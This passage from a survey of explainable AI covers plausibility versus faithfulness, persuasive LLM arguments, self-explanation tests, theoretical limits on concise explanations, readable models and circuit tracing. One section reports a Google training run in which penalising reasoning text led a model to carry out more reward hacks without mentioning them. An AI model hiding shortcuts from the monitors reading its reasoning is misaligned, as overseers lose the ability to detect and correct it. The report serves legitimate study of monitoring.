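*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing them with human-written ones. The paper criticises both practices for ignoring who the reader is. Technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis may impress a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. The paper adds that people explain the same decision in different ways, so a single human explanation is a poor standard.

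Expert raters would measure plausibility better, but they still wouldn't measure faithfulness. A doctor knows medicine but doesn't know how the network reached its diagnosis. If the network used bad medical reasoning, a faithful explanation would contain that reasoning, and the doctor would probably rate it low.

### Trained users and prediction tests

Data scientists also trust explanations too much. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197, to learn whether the tools helped people notice common problems in building and evaluating models. One tool was SHAP, and the other was a model made of additive curves, which a user can read directly. The data scientists over-trusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The additive curves are the model itself,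 so they represent it exactly. People can evidently draw wrong conclusions from faithful explanations as well as unfaithful ones.

Asking people to predict what the model will do is a better test of an explanation than asking them to rate it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods this way on text and tabular data. In one kind of test, people predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, studied examples with explanations, and then made predictions again without seeing explanations. In the other, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output after a change to the input, both with and without an explanation.

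Few of the methods Hase and Bansal tested clearly helped people predict a model's behavior. LIME helped on tabular data, and a method that compares an input with typical examples helped people predict how the model would respond to changed inputs. People also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. This is good evidence that people can't tell by reading an explanation whether it has taught them anything about the model.

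An explanation can make predictions worse, as AtomEx's scorecards did on photos where their output differed from the network's. It can also lead readers to trust a model they would otherwise reject, as in the bail study.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, even a wrong one. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far such arguments change people's minds. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are quiet and private, and the argument against was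 that many people share one.

Palta and colleagues had picked GPT-4o in a smaller study, where four people chose the most believable explanation from those written by four models. This was sensible because they needed a persuasive writer. Using the same kind of vote to choose an explanation method would also select for persuasiveness.

The main study collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments. The table shows the change in the average rating. Each cell gives the figure for social questions first, then the one for common-sense questions.

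| Argument shown | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | +0.47, +0.45 | −0.26, −0.44 |
| Against the answer | −0.49, −0.45 | −1.39, −1.08 |
| Both | +0.05, −0.17 | −0.75, −0.65 |

The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, and most adults can answer these questions without help. Even so, an argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than one point on average. Oddly, arguments for correct answers also lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers start to wonder whether it is only plausible.

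Replacing human raters with language models doesn't solve the problem. Arguments for wrong answers raised the average ratings that models gave by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice as much as they raised people's.

GPT-4o was asked to write these arguments, not to explain its own answers, so the study measures persuasion rather than unfaithfulness. But it shows that the same model can give persuasive reasons for and against the same answer, so how persuasive a reason is provides very weak evidence that the model used it.

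Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied explanations of answers that a model had actually given. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each, taken from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Most participants could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and half were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

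Each group of 25 participants saw a different kind of explanation. One group read R1's full reasoning, and another read a summary of it. Two more groups read text that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. One of these groups read an argument for R1's answer, and the other read arguments for and against it. The last column shows how often participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

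| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

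Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a weaker claim. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points, or about four judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Of the answers participants accepted, 47.3% were wrong in the group with no explanation, the highest share of any group, and 40.9% were wrong in the group given arguments for and against, the lowest.

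In the helpfulness ratings, participants were most likely to say that they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read an argument that a different model, V3, had written afterwards, and least likely when they read the text that R1 had generated before answering. R1's text may not be a faithful account of its computation either, and it was probably harder to read. But V3's argument had no part in producing the answer, and 83% of responses still credited it with showing where the answer came from.

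Participants were also more likely to believe an answer when they felt they understood it. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they rated R1's full reasoning as helpful, compared with 35.6% when they rated it as unhelpful, but fewer of their judgements were right (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Participants gave this rating after judging the answer, so believing the answer may have made the reasoning seem helpful, rather than the other way round.

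Palod and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training contributes to the problem. Developers train language models on human feedback to give responses that people like, and this may favour explanations that satisfy the reader. If so, the selection in the lending example happens during training as well as when researchers choose between methods.

### Written reasoning under pressure

A training run at Google shows how this kind of selection can work. Many current language models generate reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

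If training penalises shortcuts and has access to the reasoning text, a model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. In the Google run, the penalty accidentally applied to the reasoning text.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

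Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the number grew in line with the signs of hacking, to 1,260. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% improvement while the behaviour got worse, and someone who counted hacking-related words would have seen a much larger one.

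In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed about the same. This is fairly strong evidence that penalizing the text caused the omissions. The run was small and did not involve a model Google released, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often released models hide shortcuts. Even at the end of the run, most shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning.

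In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the passage from Google's report and adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning text contains. A model with more of this control could more easily leave something out of that text. One response is to generate explanations from the model's activations instead of its written reasoning.

### What self-explanations get right

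None of this makes the explanations that language models give of their own answers worthless. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each test had these steps:

1. The model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
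2. An observer sees the answer and a similar question, in which up to two facts about the patient are different. The observer predicts the model's answer to this second question.
3. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's real answer.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

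If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer.

Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, and even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer could have reached a gain of only 77.8%.

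To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other four families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

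The drop was consistent but small. Between 88% and 95% of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first model's internal workings. Another language model could therefore have supplied most of the information that made these explanations useful, by giving plausible reasons for the same answer. Plausible reasons can be good predictors of how models behave when models mostly do what sensible readers expect.

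Explanations fail when a model does something unexpected. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader of its explanation would have predicted that it would continue. The average gain from explanations was only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

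The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all the observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and in up to 15.1% for the smallest. Readers have no obvious way to recognise these cases in advance.

The observers in these tests were five language models, so human readers could gain more or less than they did. Also, as networks A and B showed, an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the computation.

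### Is usefulness enough?

Many readers want help making a good decision and don't need to know how the model works. Sun treats how much an explanation helps users achieve their goal as a separate property, called utility. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer, although these arguments were not meant to describe R1's computation. The difference was small enough to be chance, but an explanation can still be useful without being faithful. A doctor who reads the evidence for and against a diagnosis can check it in the patient's records, and the check is just as good whatever the model did internally.

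Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that explanations should help people make informed decisions and act effectively, and that researchers should test directly whether they do. They suggest that language models could present arguments for people to evaluate, with people making the final decision. They also hold that usefulness cannot replace faithfulness, because acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe.

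These positions are compatible if we separate two uses of explanations. Someone deciding whether an answer is right can treat the explanation as an argument and check its facts. This doesn't work for someone asking why a system made a particular decision about them, because the facts they need are about the system. A loan applicant can confirm that their income is low and still be misled by that explanation if the lender's model rejected them for another reason.

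European law makes a demand of this second kind. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result, and must do so in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

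The words "actually applied" and "intelligible" mean that an explanation must be both accurate and understandable, so one that is merely convincing or merely accurate does not qualify. The court said that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by running its model on changed inputs, without knowing how the model computes its answer. For network A at (0, 1), the explanation could be that the output would have been 1 if x1 had been 1. This is true and easy to understand, but it is equally true of network B. A company might therefore satisfy the ruling by accurately describing its model's behaviour, even though the phrase "actually applied" seems to require more.

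The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could then compare the explanation with the procedure, which the customer could not do alone.

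## Must a readable explanation leave something out?

The European court's ruling requires explanations of automated decisions to be concise and true to the procedure applied. Some functions have no explanation that is both concise and true to them, because there are far more functions than short explanations.

### More functions than explanations

Five inputs that are each 0 or 1 have 2^5 = 32 possible combinations. A function that outputs 0 or 1 can have either output for each combination, so there are 2^32 such functions, about 4.3 billion. Suppose an explanation is a string of 20 bits in some agreed code. There are 2^20 of these strings, about a million, and each can identify at most one function. So at most one function in 4,096 has an exact 20-bit explanation, whatever the code. With 32 bits, an exact explanation is always possible because it can list all 32 outputs.

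This limit weakens quickly if the explanation may contain errors, because each string then also covers the functions that differ in a few places from the one it describes.

| Errors allowed, out of 32 answers | Functions each string covers | Largest share of functions that 20 bits could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 33 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 529 | 13% |
| 3 | 5,489 | no limit from counting |

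Three errors in 32 answers is a fidelity of about 91%, and at that level counting alone doesn't rule anything out. Counting also can't show whether a particular function has a short explanation. Most of the 4.3 billion functions follow no pattern, but people usually train networks on tasks that have one.

### Length depends on vocabulary

The parity of five binary inputs follows a very simple rule. It is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we fit a decision tree that tests one input per node and never tests all five on the same path. Every leaf then has at least one untested input. Switching that input changes the parity but not the tree's output, so each leaf is right for exactly half of the input combinations that reach it. The tree's fidelity is therefore 50%, no better than guessing. An exact tree has to test every input on every path, which takes 31 internal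 nodes.

A linear surrogate does just as badly. The average output is 1/2 whether x1 is 0 or 1, and the same holds for the other inputs, so least squares gives every input a weight of 0. A reader would conclude that no input matters, although switching any one of them always changes the output.

Yet one English sentence describes parity exactly. TREPAN's m-of-n tests also give a fairly short description, since five nodes are enough to test whether at least one, two, three, four or five of the inputs are 1. Readability therefore depends on the available words as well as on length. But the reader must already know the words, because anyone could define a new word as "whatever this network computes" and use it as an exact but useless one-word explanation.

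### The shortest program

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. That constant matters little for long programs but a great deal for a function of five inputs.

Rao's central theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model, by this measure, must differ from the model on at least one input. This is true almost by definition, because if the two agreed on every input, the explanation's short program would also compute the model's function, and the model would be equally simple.

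It is easy to read too much into the theorem, which concerns the complexity of a network's behaviour rather than its size. If a network with a million weights computes parity, a very short program explains its behaviour exactly. An auditor also can't use the theorem to tell whether a given network's behaviour is simple or complex, because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Even the shortest program for a function may be too dense for anyone to follow.

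Rao also considers smooth functions, whose outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Such a function can be explained by dividing the input space into a grid of cells and giving one output value for each. If L is 1, each input lies between 0 and 1, and we accept errors of up to 0.1, Rao's construction needs 64 cells for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for ten. These grids are fine enough for every function with this L, including the worst, but some of these functions have much shorter explanations. For example, "output x1" fully describes one of them in two words, however many other inputs there are.

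Some of Rao's stronger claims don't hold as stated. Rao claims that for nearly all functions with n binary inputs, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of 2^n answers is wrong at least a quarter of the time. But with ten inputs, an explanation could list 768 of the 1,024 answers, give 0 for the rest, and typically be wrong on only about an eighth of all inputs. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% as long as the full list. Rao also claims that local explanations of smooth functions can always be very short. That proof works only for neighbourhoods so small that a single output value describes them well enough. In larger neighbourhoods, the explanation may need many values.

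Rao concludes from these limits that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That seems right if "unrestricted" includes systems whose behaviour has no short description. But regulators can ask for less, as the European court did.

### What can a reader rule out?

A local explanation covers only one prediction, so it might seem to avoid these limits. But people usually want to draw some conclusion from it about other inputs, such as what would happen if they earned more. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study when such conclusions are justified. They start from a class of functions, F, which contains everything the model could be as far as the reader knows. They then compare two sets:

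- the functions in F that give the model's output at the input x0
- the functions in F that give this output and would also receive the same explanation at x0

The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a random sample of other inputs on which a function in the larger set produces outputs that no function in the smaller set can match. Otherwise, every pattern of outputs that was possible before we read the explanation is still possible afterwards.

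Suppose a model with one input outputs 1 at x = 0.5, and its gradient there is 2. A reader who knows that the model is linear can work out that it computes 2x and so outputs 1.6 at 0.8. A reader who knows only that the model is differentiable can't rule out any output at 0.8. We can take any differentiable function that outputs 1 at 0.5, bend it within a tiny region around 0.5 until its gradient there is 2, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. A random sample of inputs almost certainly misses 0.5, so we can make the region small enough to avoid every sampled point.

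Gradients can be uninformative even when a function stays very close to a straight line, because small ripples, like those in x + 0.01 sin(1000x), can change the gradient completely.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below €20,000 and debts above €5,000", together with its precision, which is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same answer as x0. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different answer from x0.

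| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

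The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP takes the whole range of inputs into account. The version studied here fills in absent features independently of the known ones. Its scores at x0 depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x0. When features vary continuously, a random sample almost certainly contains no such points. A deep tree can therefore produce any outputs on the sample and still have the given SHAP scores at x0. SHAP is uninformative even when the model is a sum of deep trees that each use one feature, although it then correctly reports each feature's contribution.

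For the classes in the middle column, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one (for anchors, this holds if the rules don't overlap). This is a problem for anyone who averages SHAP values to learn how a model behaves in general.

A gradient is informative about nearby inputs when the reader also has a guarantee about the model. Suppose the gradient at x0 is 2, and the reader knows that it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Moving 0.1 to the right must then raise the output by between 0.195 and 0.205. If a developer can prove that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of x0, the gradient is informative there even when the model could be very irregular elsewhere. An anchor with 100% precision and a counterfactual that is certain to be the closest one are informative without any limit on the model's complexity, because each determines the model's prediction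 for a whole region. In practice, search methods find a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

The definition is strict, because it counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty. An anchor with a precision of 95% is uninformative under the theorem, since the model could give the other answer at every sampled point that meets the rule. But a new person drawn at random from those who meet the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same answer, which is surely worth knowing. A counterfactual is also useful to an applicant who can make exactly the change it describes. Günther and colleagues leave extending the definition to probable conclusions for future work, and accept that uninformative explanations can be good heuristics for debugging.

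Their results cover only tabular data, and they regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Still, they show that the problem Bilodeau and colleagues found for complete and linear attributions also affects gradients, rules and counterfactuals. Anyone who provides an explanation should therefore include whatever they can prove about the model's smoothness or size.

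### How simple are trained networks?

These theorems allow the model to be any function in a very large class. A trained network is one particular function, and researchers can look inside it to see how much of it a short description captures.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences. A short account of how they work is that the attention head gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

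This account leaves very little out. The main table that determines attention has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but one pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Roughly 64 values therefore describe nearly all of the table. The network also has a part that adjusts attention by a number's position in the sequence. Setting it to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

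It is hard to prove that leaving such parts out of a description is harmless, even when it seems so. Gross and colleagues used their account to prove minimum accuracies for the networks. The most direct proof runs a network on all 16.8 million sequences. Shorter proofs replace some of these runs with reasoning about the network's structure, and assume that whatever the account doesn't explain harms accuracy as much as possible. The table compares three of their 102 proof strategies.

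| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's paths separately, and check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the one that runs every sequence, and its proven accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the proven accuracy by 25 more points. The networks themselves are equally accurate in every case, so these drops measure how much the shorter proofs fail to establish.

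Faithfulness also affects how high an accuracy a proof can establish. Some of the shortest proofs treat the attention table as if it contained only its strongest pattern, and they could establish higher accuracy for networks where this was closer to the truth. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the accuracy established. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this reason, for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any account of a network's internal causes.

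The main obstacle is small errors without any pattern. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues could approximate each matrix closely by a single pattern. But when they assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the total error they calculated was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof useless. The errors mostly don't build up like this in the actual network, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

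For these networks, a readable account can describe nearly everything that matters to the output, and what it leaves out is mostly noise. But a person could program the task in one line, and the networks lack components found in most transformers. Networks trained on messier tasks seem less simple. For example, even Gao and colleagues' rules based on internal variables missed about a third of the language models' mistakes.

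### Using a readable model instead

If a readable explanation of a network is likely to be incomplete, one response is to avoid using the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation disagrees with the model 10% of the time and a reader can't tell when, the reader can't fully trust it for any given case.

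This claim is slightly too strong for networks in general, since the one-sentence explanation of parity is exact. But even then, by Rudin's argument, anyone who has found the sentence should use it instead of the network.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of these, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules found by an algorithm called CORELS performed about as well. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

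- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- of any age with more than three prior offences

COMPAS, however, is not a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it, so the comparison is better evidence against secret models than against complex ones.

Rudin's more general argument concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, so this set is often large, and a large set probably contains a readable model. This argument avoids the counting problem because the readable model doesn't have to imitate the network. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree in up to 20% of cases. A task may therefore have a good readable model even if a particular network trained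 on it has no good readable explanation.

Rudin reports little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a 2018 competition to explain a black-box credit model, black boxes and models that were readable in themselves performed equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

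However, the trees that Craven and Shavlik learned directly from data were 3 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate than their networks. Rudin would reply that the algorithm they used, C4.5, adds one test at a time and can miss the best small tree. Newer algorithms such as CORELS search for the best small model and can prove they have found it, but the search is hard and may need expert help.

This position is harder to defend for images. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The final sum is readable and is what the network computes, but ordinary hidden layers still produce the features that the network compares.

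Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This requirement seems easy to justify for lending or bail decisions, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement.

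### Explanations as idealisations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that many developers consider deep networks significantly more accurate for tasks such as translation and visual recognition. People still need explanations of the black boxes used for those tasks, and Fleisher argues that such explanations can provide genuine understanding even though they are partly false.

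The argument is a response to what Fleisher calls the rationalisation objection, that a method like LIME can't provide much understanding of a network because it computes something different and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the same reasoning would imply that much of science provides little understanding. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they didn't interact. They do interact, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate because it allows for this. But students who learn the ideal gas law still come to understand something true about gases.

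Scientists call deliberate falsehoods like this idealisations. Fleisher names three benefits of idealisations that LIME's linear models also have. They make a model simple enough to understand. They show what makes no important difference, as when LIME greys out most of a photo. They also draw attention to one causal pattern among many. In an example from the LIME paper, focusing on one pattern revealed that a classifier was using the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

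The comparison shows that an inaccurate explanation can still be worth something, but it doesn't show that a given inaccuracy is harmless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has not usually required strict fidelity to the truth, but gives an example of an idealisation that failed. To save computation, a Dutch government institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could spread much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the simplification.

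A lending surrogate can fail in the same way, by treating postcode as unimportant when the network relies on it. Fleisher treats the three benefits only as evidence, to be weighed with a model's predictive success. But if postcode and income nearly always go together in the data, high fidelity would not reveal this mistake.

Physicists also know roughly when the gas law works and when it breaks down, an advantage that most explanations of networks lack. LIME's linear model usually comes without stated limits, although the kind of guarantee that Günther and colleagues describe would provide them.

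Rudin would keep the methods but call their results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The name probably matters little to a developer looking for faults, but it matters more to someone who is owed a reason. Fleisher holds that if a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, this must be what actually caused the rejection, or the bank has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. So an idealised account could help the bank's engineers understand their model and still be unacceptable in a rejection letter if it left out the postcode that decided the case.

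## Can a surrogate copy the computation as well as the outputs?

A surrogate fitted only to a network's outputs may compute them differently from the network. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the list alone doesn't identify the algorithm. But if two algorithms also have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Researchers who want to describe a network's computation have therefore moved from imitating its outputs to imitating its internal parts, one layer at a time.

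### Sparse features and transcoders

Most of this work is on transformers, which combine attention heads with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer consists of neurons and processes the information at each position in a text separately. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

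Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time and many of which seem to match recognisable concepts. But they describe what the activations contain, not how the network computes with them. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that each feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, which makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer. They studied transcoders as a solution. A transcoder is a surrogate for one MLP layer that takes the layer's input and predicts its output, using sparse features in place of neurons.

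### Circuit tracing, step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the network's state at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the weights with which they write to layer ℓ. Training minimises

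sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

where y(ℓ) is the real output of the MLP, and the penalty grows with the number and strength of active features. This is the same trade-off between fidelity and complexity as for a decision tree, but applied to internal values.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token (a word or part of a word). The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

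Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. Errors build up because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it. The test also excluded easy cases, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a surrogate that disagrees this often is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

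The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original network on the prompt, record each head's attention pattern, and hold these patterns fixed. They also fix the factors the network uses to rescale its activations, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. For example, if an MLP output is 0.9 and the transcoder predicts 0.7, the error term is 0.2.

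The local model now matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt. Its fidelity there is 100% even if the transcoder is bad, so this figure is not evidence that the features are right.

Fixing attention also makes the direct effects between features linear, so the effect of one feature on another is simple to compute:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

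An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. A full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and manually group features with similar roles.

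The transcoder is a global surrogate trained on a wide range of text, but its explanations are local because each graph explains one token of one response. Ameisen and colleagues would prefer a single diagram that holds for all prompts. The transcoder does have fixed weights between its features, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so those weights have no effect in practice.

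### What the graphs leave out

Error terms have no explanation, so a path that starts at one can't be traced back any further. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the other 39% to error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to tokens. Some prompts are much harder to trace. When a request for malware randomly mixed capital and lowercase letters, almost all the nodes at the affected words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the model's refusal.

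Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active at the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified that option, because that step depended on attention.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

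### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In one of the successes, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contains both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which, together with features that promote the names of capitals, promote "Austin". The second runs more directly from Dallas to "Austin".

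The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations inside Haiku itself.

| Change inside Haiku | Effect on other features | Haiku's output |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, while "say a capital" features hardly change | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | "Say Austin" features weaken | Words that aren't capitals |
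| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features | – | Sacramento |

The researchers found the California features by tracing a second prompt, which asked about Oakland instead of Dallas. Replacing the Texas features with the California ones is the most convincing of these tests, because damaging a network can change its answer for many reasons, but damage alone would rarely produce the capital of the state the researchers had put in. If the model had used only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have produced Sacramento.

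### Why interventions test more than fidelity does

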